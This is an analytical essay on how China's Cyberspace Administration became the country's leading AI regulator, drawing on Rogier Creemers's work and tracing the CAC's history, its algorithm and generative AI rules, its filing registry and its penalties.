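# Rogier Creemers on the Cyberspace Administration of China as the Country's Leading AI Regulator

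## Creemers, the CAC and the other agencies that govern technology in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, personal data and AI services open to the public in China. It is both a Communist Party office and a state agency. Since 2021 it has written the country's main binding rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated media and generative AI, usually together with several ministries. China has no single AI law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the CAC and other authorities built the country's AI regime mostly by issuing measures for one technology at a time.

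Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese law and technology policy at Leiden University, has written about the CAC and its predecessor for about a decade. He explains that the CAC gained its role in AI because it already had power over online content, which it interpreted as covering the algorithms that recommend content and the models that generate it.

### Creemers and his work

Creemers trained in Sinology and international relations, then completed a doctorate in law at Maastricht University in 2012 with a thesis on audiovisual piracy and media control in China. His Leiden University staff page, *Rogier Creemers*, lists him as an assistant professor and as leader of "The Smart State", a project on big data, AI and law in China for which he won a Dutch research council grant in 2017. He published mostly on copyright, broadcasting and censorship before turning to cybersecurity, data protection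 and AI. This background is relevant to his account of AI regulation because he traces the origins of that regulation to media control.

Creemers co-founded DigiChina, a joint project with Stanford University and the think tank New America that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. In 2021 he co-translated the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which became the Algorithm Provisions of March 2022. He also contributed to a commentary on the draft with the policy analysts Helen Toner and Paul Triolo.

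The Leiden Asia Centre's summary of Creemers's 2021 report, *China's Cyber Governance Institutions*, describes a system under Xi Jinping's personal leadership, made up of numerous party and state bodies, think tanks, technical organisations and industry alliances, whose relationships are complex and often conflicting. Creemers also wrote a chapter, "The Cyberspace Administration of China: A Portrait", with the legal scholar Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School. It directly follows the introduction in *The Emergence of China's Smart State* (Creemers, Papagianneas and Knight 2023). Zhang's 2024 review of the book in *The China Quarterly* calls the chapter the first in-depth academic analysis of the CAC that the reviewer knows of. Earlier research on Chinese regulators had found that new agencies lacked authority. In Zhang's summary, Horsley and Creemers show that the CAC instead rose fast, because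 the central party-state gave it resources and because the growth of online content and the need to protect users' data gave it opportunities.

Creemers states his views most compactly in a late 2023 interview in *The Diplomat* (Kuo, *In a League of Its Own*). Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, misquotes the interview by crediting Creemers with calling the CAC "the world's most powerful digital institution", a phrase from Kuo's question. Creemers answered, a little more cautiously, that the CAC is "arguably in a league of its own".

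### From propaganda sub-office to party institution

Before 2011, no single agency ran the Chinese internet. In *Cyber China*, Creemers (2016) describes a bureaucracy whose parts had different goals during the 2000s. Telecoms officials wanted as many people online as possible, the police were building surveillance systems, and propaganda officials treated websites as an extension of newspapers and television. One absurd result was that the game World of Warcraft went offline for a year because the press regulator and the Ministry of Culture could not agree on which of them licensed it. Social media exposed a more serious weakness in 2011, when messages and pictures from a train crash near Wenzhou reached millions of people within minutes and propaganda officials visibly failed to control their spread. Rules requiring bloggers to register under their real names had existed since the mid-2000s,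 but internet companies were reluctant to punish their own users and government departments rarely pressed them to.

In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the State Internet Information Office to unify this work. According to Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022), the new office sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Party's External Propaganda Office. One official directed both the new office and the Information Office, and was also a vice director of the Central Propaganda Department. The new office's mission was to manage online content and news, and to investigate and punish websites. Creemers notes that at first it had no staff of its own and its formal authority was unclear. It gained staff and some independence only under Xi, when it also got a new director, Lu Wei. Lu, the former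 head of Beijing's municipal propaganda department, immediately began campaigns against online rumours and web media.

In 2014 the State Internet Information Office gained a place near the top of the Party and a legal mandate. In February the Party announced a leading group on cybersecurity and digital policy, chaired by Xi, and merged the group's office with the State Internet Information Office. In August the State Council "re-organised" the merged office and authorised it to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. Its English name became Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), though its Chinese name stayed the same. The CAC has since cited the August authorisation as a legal basis for some of its rules and penalties, so its power over content is older than any of the statutes that now support it.

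In *China's Cybersecurity Regime*, Creemers (2022) treats 2014 as the start of a centralisation that culminated in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. He told Kuo that this law consolidated the State Council's earlier decision by classing undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk, which kept the CAC as the primary content regulator. The law also put the CAC in charge of coordinating other ministries' cybersecurity work, which soon led to friction with the police.

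In March 2018, as part of a reorganisation of Party and state institutions, the Party turned the leading group into a permanent body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council confirmed that the CAC was one of the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC also took over the national computer emergency response centre, which handles cyber incidents, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (US-China Business Council, 2021).

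Two laws extended the CAC's remit to data in 2021. Under the Data Security Law it coordinates online data security and regulates exports of important data, and under the Personal Information Protection Law it plans and supervises personal data protection. The CAC, which had begun with websites, could then claim authority over almost any organisation that operates online. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article on governing the "online ecosystem" for the Party journal *Qiushi*, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen (2026) wrote that governance has extended from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

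### One body with two nameplates

Creemers describes the CAC with a stock phrase of Chinese administration, "one body with two nameplates" (*yige jigou, liangge paizi*), meaning a single organisation that acts under two official names. Its party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Under that name it supplies the commission with information and helps carry out its decisions. The commission's members include the heads of the main party and state bodies in digital policy, as well as the central bank and the military. Under its state name, the CAC issues rules, licenses online news services, fines companies and meets foreign governments. The two offices have the same leaders and address, and Horsley presumes in a DigiChina article that other staff overlap too. When Horsley was writing, the CAC's website alternated between a banner with the hammer and sickle and one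 with the State Council's logo.

Formally, the CAC is more a Party body than a state one. The State Council's 2018 list of its institutions mentions the CAC only to explain that it belongs under the Central Committee, and the statutes that give the CAC its powers treat it as separate from "State Council departments". But the State Council still makes appointments to it. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported in September that the State Council had named Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC in the same announcement as a new vice minister of industry and information technology. Horsley found in 2022 that the State Council made such appointments only after the Party had announced the official's Party position.

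Creemers argues that the CAC has more political clout than an ordinary ministry because its authority derives from the Central Committee, a point that matters to his account of AI. The arrangement also leaves those it regulates with less recourse. Horsley found that the CAC publishes no budget, organisational chart or annual report on open government information, although most administrative agencies do. She found no lawsuit against the central body. The evidence on local branches was mixed. A court ruled in 2019 that the Harbin branch was not an administrative organ that people could sue, but the Shanghai branch was a defendant in 2020 and seems not to have contested its status.

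Cory concludes that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a given decision reflects regulatory policy, party direction or both. That may be right for individual cases, but it is too sweeping for the CAC's rulemaking. According to Horsley, the CAC makes rules much like any other regulator. It usually publishes drafts for comment, often for the standard 30 days, and often writes them with other agencies.

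Creemers got one detail of the party connection wrong when he told Kuo that "CAC directors are ex officio heads of the CPD", the Central Propaganda Department. They are deputy heads. In 2022 Horsley listed Zhuang's titles as deputy director of that department, director of the commission's office and director of the CAC, in that order, and the byline of Zhuang's December 2026 article lists them the same way. The department's head is Li Shulei, a member of the Politburo, as a caption in Xinhua's *Symposium held to study Xi's works on culture* (2026) confirms. The CAC's director is therefore one level lower in the propaganda system than the interview suggests, but this does not affect Creemers' larger point that the CAC has kept close links with the system it came from.

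The CAC has the same double identity in the provinces and cities, where most enforcement takes place. Creemers describes the national CAC as mainly a rule-setting body that handles only the most important cases itself, such as that of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which it fined 8 billion yuan. Local branches differ in competence, and the strongest tend to be in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. A 2025 study in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, which Cory cites, found that priorities also differ, even within one province, with some municipal branches putting surveillance first and others the growth of the local digital economy.

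### The other agencies

John Lee, writing for the French institute Ifri (2022), called the institutions that govern Chinese cyberspace a "noodle bowl". Besides the CAC, four of them matter most for AI.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for the telecoms and technology industries. It licenses telecoms operators and has drawn up standards for deciding which industrial data count as "important" and so need extra protection.

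The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs research policy and took an early lead in planning for AI. In a July 2026 interview with ISDP (2026), a Swedish policy institute, Tom Abram said that MOST handles AI ethics and that the CAC is the central actor in regulation itself.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police ministry. Acharya (2026), in a paper for an Indian military think tank, describes its role in the system as cybercrime and domestic enforcement. The ministry also administers real-name registration for online services and has its own powers over network security.

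The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner. It drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and oversees the National Data Bureau, which opened in October 2023 to promote the use of data in the economy. The bureau's first director, Liu Liehong, was previously a deputy director of the CAC. Zhang doubts that the CAC, despite its rise since 2014, has overtaken either the NDRC or the Central Propaganda Department in practice.

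These bodies often act together. In 2023, all four joined the CAC, the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator in issuing the Interim Measures on generative AI. Cory notes that in November 2024 the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator jointly began an enforcement campaign against abuses of algorithms on online platforms.

### How Chinese rules rank

Chinese legislation comes in ranks, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one.

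| Rank | Who issues it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Regulation on the Administration of Network Data Security |
| Ministry-level rule (also "departmental rule") | One or more central agencies | Algorithm Provisions, Deep Synthesis Provisions, Interim Measures on generative AI |
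| Regulatory document | Agencies or party offices | Opinions and notices |

The CAC's AI rules are on the third line. "Provisions" and "measures" are ordinary titles for ministry-level rules, and interim rules are just as binding as others. An agency may issue rules only within its own field. If a subject falls within several agencies' fields, they must issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council to regulate, which helps explain why seven agencies issued the Interim Measures together.

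Rank also limits punishment, because a ministry-level rule can create only mild penalties of its own, such as warnings and fines under a ceiling that the State Council sets. To impose a heavier penalty, the agency has to show that a company broke a law or an administrative regulation. Opinions and notices issued by administrative agencies are not legally enforceable.

The CAC also drafts laws and regulations that it has no power to adopt. In 2021 the State Council assigned it to lead the drafting of the network data regulation. Conventus Law reports that in July 2026 the CAC released a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law, which only the legislature can pass. The draft includes duties on AI content and recommendation algorithms. Law professors have also written AI bills, but these have no official standing.

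The CAC's own place in the ranking was uncertain for some years. Its website has presented its rules as departmental rules since 2017, but State Council agencies usually issue those, and the CAC is formally a party institution. Horsley noted in a DigiChina article that the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "laws, administrative regulations, and CAC provisions", where a statute would normally end the list with departmental rules. Horsley suggested that CAC provisions might become a new category of legislation, or that they might be closer to regulatory documents or internal party rules. In March 2023 the legislature revised the Legislation Law so that institutions specified by law may also issue departmental rules. That wording seems to cover the CAC, and it took effect four months before the agency and its six partners issued the Interim Measures.

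## How Creemers explains the CAC's lead on AI rules

Creemers argues that the CAC, rather than the industry or science ministry, wrote China's first binding rules on AI because it already regulated online content and treated each new AI technology as another way of selecting or producing that content. He made this argument in pieces, across interviews and comments on two CAC drafts in 2021 and 2023. The ranking of Chinese legislation determines what kind of rule the CAC may issue, but it does not explain why the CAC wrote these rules first.

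### From removing content to ranking it

Creemers starts from the authority over online content that the CAC has held since 2014. The familiar forms of content control in China are censorship and propaganda. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Creemers wrote that the CAC's draft regulations on recommendation algorithms were its first comprehensive effort to control how platforms present and prioritise content.

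Creemers attributed the CAC's lead to the growing abundance of information. People with one newspaper see most of what is in it, so officials who control the newspaper control what those people read. Users of a video app see only a tiny fraction of its videos, chosen by an algorithm. Even if censors delete every banned video, they don't control which of the others users see. An agency responsible for content, such as the CAC, therefore had grounds to regulate the algorithm too.

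The history of the rules supports Creemers's explanation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, traced them back through state media and earlier regulations in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). He found that they began with official alarm about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories people saw. Their final text never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Regulators were trying to solve a content problem and ended up regulating AI because the platforms were using it.

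Creemers also explains why this control took the form of published rules. In an interview with Schoenmakers (2021), *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, he said that propaganda authorities constantly tell media organisations, often by phone, how to treat a topic and what to put first. Under Xi, the Party wants a legal basis for such instructions. Creemers attributed this to centralisation, bureaucratic discipline, a certain amount of transparency, and populism, rather than to an intention to constrain the state. He said officials could already get an article promoted on Toutiao fairly easily, and the draft gave them a clear and non-negotiable process for doing so.

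The Algorithm Provisions, in force since March 2022, require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to let staff intervene in lists of top searches and hot topics so the lists conform to "mainstream value orientations". They also contain many rules that have little to do with content. Users may turn off recommendations, delete the tags that platforms use to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their rights. Companies may not charge people unreasonably different prices based on their characteristics, and they must protect fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

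Creemers noticed that the draft included clauses on rest breaks for delivery riders, which the CAC's authority over content does not explain. He connected them instead with growing public concern about consumers and workers, and with the Party's paternalism about the morality of online services.

### Generative AI as one more kind of content production

The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, extended the CAC's rules from ranking content to producing it. They cover AI that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Providers must review prompts and outputs, by software or by hand, and put a digital watermark on everything their systems produce. They must also add a conspicuous label where the result might mislead the public. They may not produce or spread "fake news". If their service edits someone's face or other biometric features, they must remind the user to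 get that person's consent.

Three months later, after the success of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. Most of the experts in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* discussed what was new in the draft, but Creemers called it "in a way" unsurprising. He wrote that since 2014 the CAC had issued very similar regulations for all kinds of online content production and distribution. The draft repeated earlier security requirements and lists of prohibited content, and it again placed liability on the major service providers.

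Later that year he told Kuo that the CAC had power over online content, "which it has taken to include AI content recommendation and generation". On this account, the CAC became the main author of AI rules by interpreting its existing powers broadly while China had no AI law that might have given the job to another agency.

### Access, data powers and the Great Rectification

Creemers gives several other reasons for the CAC's strength, none of them specific to AI. The first is its access to the top leadership through Xi's commission on digital policy. That access probably helps the CAC against ministries that lack it. It explains less about the rules themselves, because Sheehan found that Xi and other top leaders occasionally gave guidance on priorities but were not the key players in shaping the rules.

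The CAC's second advantage is its responsibility for personal data, which Creemers told Kuo was the most important area of digital regulation after content. Companies might train models on personal data and collect more from their users, which gave the CAC another basis for regulating AI. For example, the April 2023 draft allowed personal information in training data only with consent or on another legal ground.

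Creemers calls the campaign to rein in China's large internet platforms between 2020 and 2022 "the Great Rectification." Chinese contacts had told him some years earlier that the government was holding off on regulation to avoid stifling a young industry, and would act once the companies were robust enough. By 2021 the companies were serving a billion people, and several agencies had reasons to intervene at the same time. The central bank saw risks to financial stability in Ant Financial's services, while the CAC was concerned about the data that smart cars collect. Creemers thought the algorithm rules were partly a signal to the companies that they were no longer special.

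He also told Schoenmakers that regulators saw the campaign as a chance to win bigger budgets, more staff and more prestige. Once one ministry acted, he said, the others did not want to be seen doing nothing. This is plausible, but he was speaking of regulators in general, and his claim is hard to check for the CAC because it publishes no budget.

How much the campaign explains the AI rules is debatable. Content control is only one of six goals that Creemers (2023) lists in *The Great Rectification*. The others are managing macroeconomic risks, addressing social concerns, remedying market imbalances, mitigating foreign risks and supporting technology development. One contributor to a later DigiChina forum objected to grouping the action against financial technology companies with the CAC's efforts since 2020 to shape online discourse. If this objection is right, the CAC might have regulated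 recommendation algorithms without any wider campaign. New rules also continued to appear after the campaign ended, though Creemers had expected this. In Kalavinka Advisors' *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, he said that the new regulatory status quo was "here to stay", with a softer tone but much the same substance.

### Rules of purpose and rules of principle

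Creemers told Schoenmakers that Chinese rules are nearly always "purpose driven", meaning that the state picks an outcome and writes fairly detailed rules to reach it. He contrasted this with privacy in Europe, which is a rule of principle. Constitutions protect privacy as a fundamental right, so European residents can assert it against individuals, companies and governments. A purpose-driven rule binds only the people whose conduct the state wants to change, and the state can revise it when circumstances change. For example, regulators may tolerate a practice while a company has 100 million users and restrict it when the company has a billion.

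This helps to explain a gap in the 2021 draft, which applied to "Internet information services", a category that runs from social media to ride-hailing. Creemers pointed out that the draft was not meant to address government bodies' use of algorithms. It gave shoppers some protection against platforms' pricing algorithms, but it didn't protect anyone against facial recognition run by the state. Some rules elsewhere, mostly regional, limited which departments could install such systems. He saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which strengthened people's rights against companies but avoided strong, enforceable rights against the state. The CAC therefore leads mostly on AI that companies offer to the public.

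China and Europe differ less on consumer protection. In the same interview, Creemers said the European Union's aims in this area were "not far removed" from China's, since both face the same problem and it has only so many solutions.

### The generative AI rules, from draft to final text

The CAC released its draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the Interim Measures followed in July. Two papers compare the texts closely enough to show which demands the CAC kept: Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and Jia and Wang's *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (2023).

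| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", without further definition | Same, but exempts organisations that do not offer the technology to the public |
| Political content | Output must reflect core socialist values | Kept, and extended to users |
| Illegal output | Prevent it from recurring within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Training data | Ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve quality |
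| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Providers must require them | Clause deleted |
| Profiling of users from their inputs | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Discrimination | Prevent it by race, nationality and gender | Longer list, including age, occupation and health |

The political content rules remained intact, as one would expect from Creemers's reading. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* notes that in practice the rules require companies to keep politically sensitive material out of training data.

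A change of wording supports Creemers even more strongly. The draft had called providers "generated content producers", a new term it did not define. The July text calls them "producers of online information content", a category from the CAC's own 2019 rules on online content, where it means people or organisations that create, reproduce or publish material. So the CAC and its partners put AI companies into an existing legal category made for publishers. Sun and Zeng point out that the fit is awkward because a chatbot's users, not its provider, prompt the output.

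Creemers's argument does less to explain why the CAC gave up some of its demands, most of which were costly or technically unrealistic. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, had objected in April that language models learn patterns and cannot tell truth from falsehood. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, had warned that the data requirements would leave Chinese developers short of training data. Baidu, SenseTime and other companies also gave their views, and Sun and Zeng think that feedback from industry and legal experts influenced the revision. The final text also has new articles that encourage AI innovation, which is mainly the job of other agencies.

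### Sheehan's account of rules built up one application at a time

Creemers emphasises how much the generative AI draft resembled earlier rules. Sheehan, writing in the same DigiChina forum, asked why the CAC needed new rules when the Deep Synthesis Provisions, then only three months old, already covered almost exactly the same applications. He answered that officials had written the provisions with deepfakes in mind. The provisions mentioned text, but officials had not designed them for chatbots with tens of millions of users, so when Chinese companies raced to copy ChatGPT, the CAC rushed out rules better suited to text.

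Sheehan calls this a "vertical" approach, in which each regulation targets one application or a group of them, whereas the EU's AI Act covers most uses of the technology at once. The vertical approach lets the regulator be precise but requires it to keep writing new rules. It can also reuse tools from earlier rules. The algorithm registry, for example, began with recommendation algorithms, and the CAC then applied it to deep synthesis and generative AI. The CAC kept its lead partly because, having written the first rules, it could write the next ones faster than a ministry starting from nothing.

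Sheehan agrees with Creemers that concern about content runs through all the early rules, but he also explains the parts that content does not cover. In 2020 a magazine article about algorithms that set dangerously short delivery times for delivery workers caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft algorithm rules had a clause on worker scheduling. Technology companies also lobbied regulators and persuaded them to say "deep synthesis" because "deepfakes" sounded ominous. Creemers's explanation is enough to account for who wrote the rules, but Sheehan's is needed to understand why they say what they do.

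The content argument is less able to explain the CAC's recent rules on human-like AI. In December 2025 the agency published a draft on AI products that "engage in emotional interaction with humans", aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a move well beyond the early focus on content controls, and Legal 500 now lists the measures among current AI rules. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a different problem from banned speech, but the measures are only a partial break with the past, since the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms already forbade platforms to addict their users. The paternalism that Creemers noted at the time explains the new measures better than his argument about content does.

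### Triolo's doubt about technical skill

In 2023 Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought it unclear whether the CAC's Party-overseen content authorities were "up to the task" of regulating chatbots. Chinese censors had spent more than two decades blocking websites and searching for forbidden words, but a list of keywords doesn't work well on a chatbot, which writes a new answer to each question. Regulating chatbots takes knowledge of the technology as well as of content. Triolo expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent, which would force companies to find their own ways of keeping models politically acceptable.

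That is roughly what happened. An article in Lawfare notes that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, avoids topics the state considers sensitive. Such refusals are evidence of the companies' skill, but they do not show that CAC officials can examine a model themselves.

The CAC does have technical help. Creemers told Kuo that it has direct authority over TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and other specialist bodies. The CAC's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, came with a mandatory technical standard, according to Covington's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025). The rules implement labelling duties from all three earlier regulations.

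OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, which reviews ten months of enforcement, credits the pairing of rules with a technical standard. But it also reports false AI flags and a thriving trade in tools that remove watermarks, and finds that much depends on each platform's business interests. Triolo's doubt now looks too strong about writing technical rules, though it still has some force about checking whether companies follow them.

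### The forecast of 2023

In his April 2023 comment, Creemers also said that Chinese generative AI was certain to face political censorship. He expected regulation and industrial policy together to push companies away from all-purpose chatbots and towards narrower services built into existing products. Baidu had just announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods for its chatbot Ernie, and Creemers observed that people do not usually ask such products for relationship advice. He thought the technology would also go into areas favoured by the five-year plan, such as health care and education in places short of doctors and teachers, and that progress would make fewer headlines than in the West.

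The main prediction was wrong. China has produced many general-purpose models, and they have made plenty of headlines. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government agency MPF, names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the Chinese models that spread in 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, calls it the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. As for relationship advice, enough people now form attachments to chatbots that the CAC has written rules about it.

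Creemers based the forecast on the April draft, before the July text dropped several of its strictest requirements. Even so, he seems to have overestimated how far content rules would narrow what companies built. DeepSeek's refusals suggest that a company can offer a general chatbot and still censor it. His explanation of why the CAC wrote the rules does not depend on this forecast.

Other parts of the forecast have been more accurate. Companies have added AI to existing products as well as offering chatbots. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance, the company behind Toutiao, added its video generator Seedance 2.0 to its popular editing app CapCut. There is less evidence on rural health care. People's Daily Online's *How AI is helping doctors and patients in China* (2026) describes a doctor in a county hospital in Guangdong using AI in diagnosis, but this is one visit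 reported by state media.

Creemers's later press comments return to industrial policy and harm. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025) quotes him as saying that Chinese companies are expected to support the government's development goals. In February 2026 he told CNN, in a comment on Seedance 2.0, "The more capable these apps become, the more potentially harmful they become" (Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNN about Sundance 2.0*, 2026, which misnames the app in its title). That month the Hollywood studios' trade association accused ByteDance of copying their characters, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The CAC's April 2023 draft had already told developers to keep material that infringes intellectual property out of their training data.

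## The algorithm registry and the penalties behind it

The CAC learns about the algorithms it regulates mainly from the companies that run them. The Algorithm Provisions created an online system, usually called the algorithm registry in English, in which companies must describe certain algorithms and assess their risks. A company that ignores this duty faces only a small fine under the provisions themselves.

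### Who has to file

The provisions cover five types of algorithm, which the law firm Han Kun lists as those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, search and filter, or schedule and dispatch. They therefore apply to a food delivery company's dispatch system as well as to a video feed. But the duty to file applies only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities".

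This phrase is older than the AI rules. The CAC and the police ministry used it in 2018 in rules on security assessments for online services. Those rules listed forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and any service with such functions attached. They also covered any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to do something in particular. The duty to file depends on what users could do with a service, whatever the company's size or intentions, so an online shop that adds a discussion forum might have to file. Officials sometimes describe the duty more broadly. In a filing guide, Guangzhou's industry bureau tells every company that serves users with recommendation algorithms to file, although the article it quotes contains the narrower condition.

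The Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the duty to companies that supply the technology behind AI-generated media, as well as those that offer it to users.

### From the form to the public list

Under Article 24 of the Algorithm Provisions, a company must file within ten working days of launching its service. It enters its name, the form of the service, and the algorithm's type and field of use. It also submits a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the description it plans to publish. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) adds that companies must disclose how they train and deploy the algorithm, including which datasets they use.

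The company follows a CAC template for the self-assessment. It first describes the algorithm's data and model, any rules for intervening in the results, and how those results are labelled. It then sets out what could go wrong and what it has done to protect users' rights, control content, and secure the model and its data. Finally, it states whether it considers the algorithm safe.

The national CAC or a provincial office has 30 working days to record a complete filing, issue a number and publish an entry. The company then displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry. If documents are missing, the regulator must refuse the filing within the same 30 working days and give reasons.

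The public sees much less than the CAC does. An entry for a recommendation algorithm briefly describes how it works and where and why the company uses it, but leaves out the self-assessment. A user can learn that a video app ranks clips by predicted interest, but not why it recommended a particular clip. Even a fuller entry might not help much. In DigiChina's 2021 forum, Toner pointed out that the tags attached to a user are only a small part of what Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, uses to choose videos. How long the user watches each one matters at least as much.

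### The separate filing for generative AI

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. When the measures took effect in August 2023, Han Kun's lawyers treated the assessment and the filing as the two core duties. A separate procedure has since developed that officials and companies often call "large model filing". A company applies to its provincial CAC office, which passes the application to the national CAC.

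This procedure involves much more testing. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC's authority, published detailed criteria in February 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse. It can refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's history and political system. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

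An app that merely calls a model already on the national list has an easier path, because the local CAC office registers it.

| Procedure | What the company submits | Who handles it | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm, with a self-assessment | National CAC or provincial office | No official running total |
| Generative AI service filing | A public service, with a security assessment | Provincial office, then national CAC | 1,245 on 31 October 2026 |
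| Local registration | An app that calls a filed model | Local CAC office | 955 on 31 October 2026 |

The two official totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, there were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the next ten months, the number of filed services grew by two-thirds and the number of registered apps more than doubled.

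The CAC publishes algorithm filings in batches. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records 487 new algorithms in August 2024. The consultancy Trivium combined the CAC's records into one spreadsheet for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* counts 3,739 generative tools in that spreadsheet in April 2025, from about 2,353 companies, with 250 to 300 more added each month. The spreadsheet lists algorithm registrations, which are far more numerous than filed services, although Gradient Flow describes it as a registry of every public generative AI service.

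### A way to grade algorithms and a tool to reuse

In his 2021 comment for DigiChina, Creemers wrote that the draft Algorithm Provisions attempted to "pierce the corporate veil". In company law, the phrase means holding owners liable for their company's actions. Creemers used it more loosely to describe a state that looks inside companies and regulates individual algorithms by type and impact. Officials would judge an algorithm's importance by its possible political consequences, its number of users, the sensitivity of its data and its influence on users' behaviour.

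Creemers compared this with how China already treated networks and data. Under the Multi-Level Protection System, network operators have stricter duties the more harm a failure of their network would cause. The Data Security Law applies the same idea to data. The CAC was therefore extending an established administrative method to algorithms.

Article 23 of the final text kept the grading scheme but sets no thresholds for users, data or influence on behaviour. Only the political criterion has a direct consequence in the provisions. A company whose algorithm meets it must register the algorithm and carry out a security assessment. This is cruder than the scheme Creemers described, but it fits his wider argument that the CAC's AI rules grew out of content control.

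Sheehan is more interested in the registry as a reusable tool, or "regulatory scaffolding", and thinks officials also gain experience with each new regulation. Events since 2023 support him. According to a CAC notice, a single filing system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services opened on 9 November 2026, and the old algorithm system closed the same day. The CAC has also applied its existing procedures to new kinds of product. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported in July that Apple Intelligence and six other AI services that run on phones had completed the generative AI filing.

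It is harder to tell whether the registry has taught officials much about the technology. Companies write the self-assessments, and outsiders cannot see how closely the CAC checks them.

### Small fines and the DiDi case

The 2021 draft set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600. Creemers explained that the CAC could not go higher because, since 1996, ministries had been unable to set larger fines for business-related breaches of their own rules. The same amount was worth far more in 1996.

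Creemers told Schoenmakers that the sum was "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba, but that the CAC might exploit a loophole by fining companies 30,000 yuan per infraction. In his example, a breach affects 10 million customers, so the maximum fine would be 300 billion yuan if each customer counted as an infraction. However, a company would have a good defence, because the Administrative Punishment Law forbids authorities from fining the same unlawful act twice, and one algorithm applied to 10 million people may well be one act.

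Creemers also expected the ceiling to rise, because the legislature had just revised that law. The State Council raised it within months, in November 2021, by letting ministries set fines of up to 100,000 yuan in most fields. The final Algorithm Provisions, issued on 31 December, allow fines up to that limit. Under Article 31, the authorities begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. A company that files false documents risks the same fine and loses its filing. Creemers's point still holds, since 100,000 yuan is also a very small sum for Alibaba.

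The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures set no fines of their own. The April 2023 draft on generative AI included fines in the same range, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the CAC and its partners removed them from the July text. They kept warnings, correction orders and suspension of the service, and otherwise referred to the penalties in national laws.

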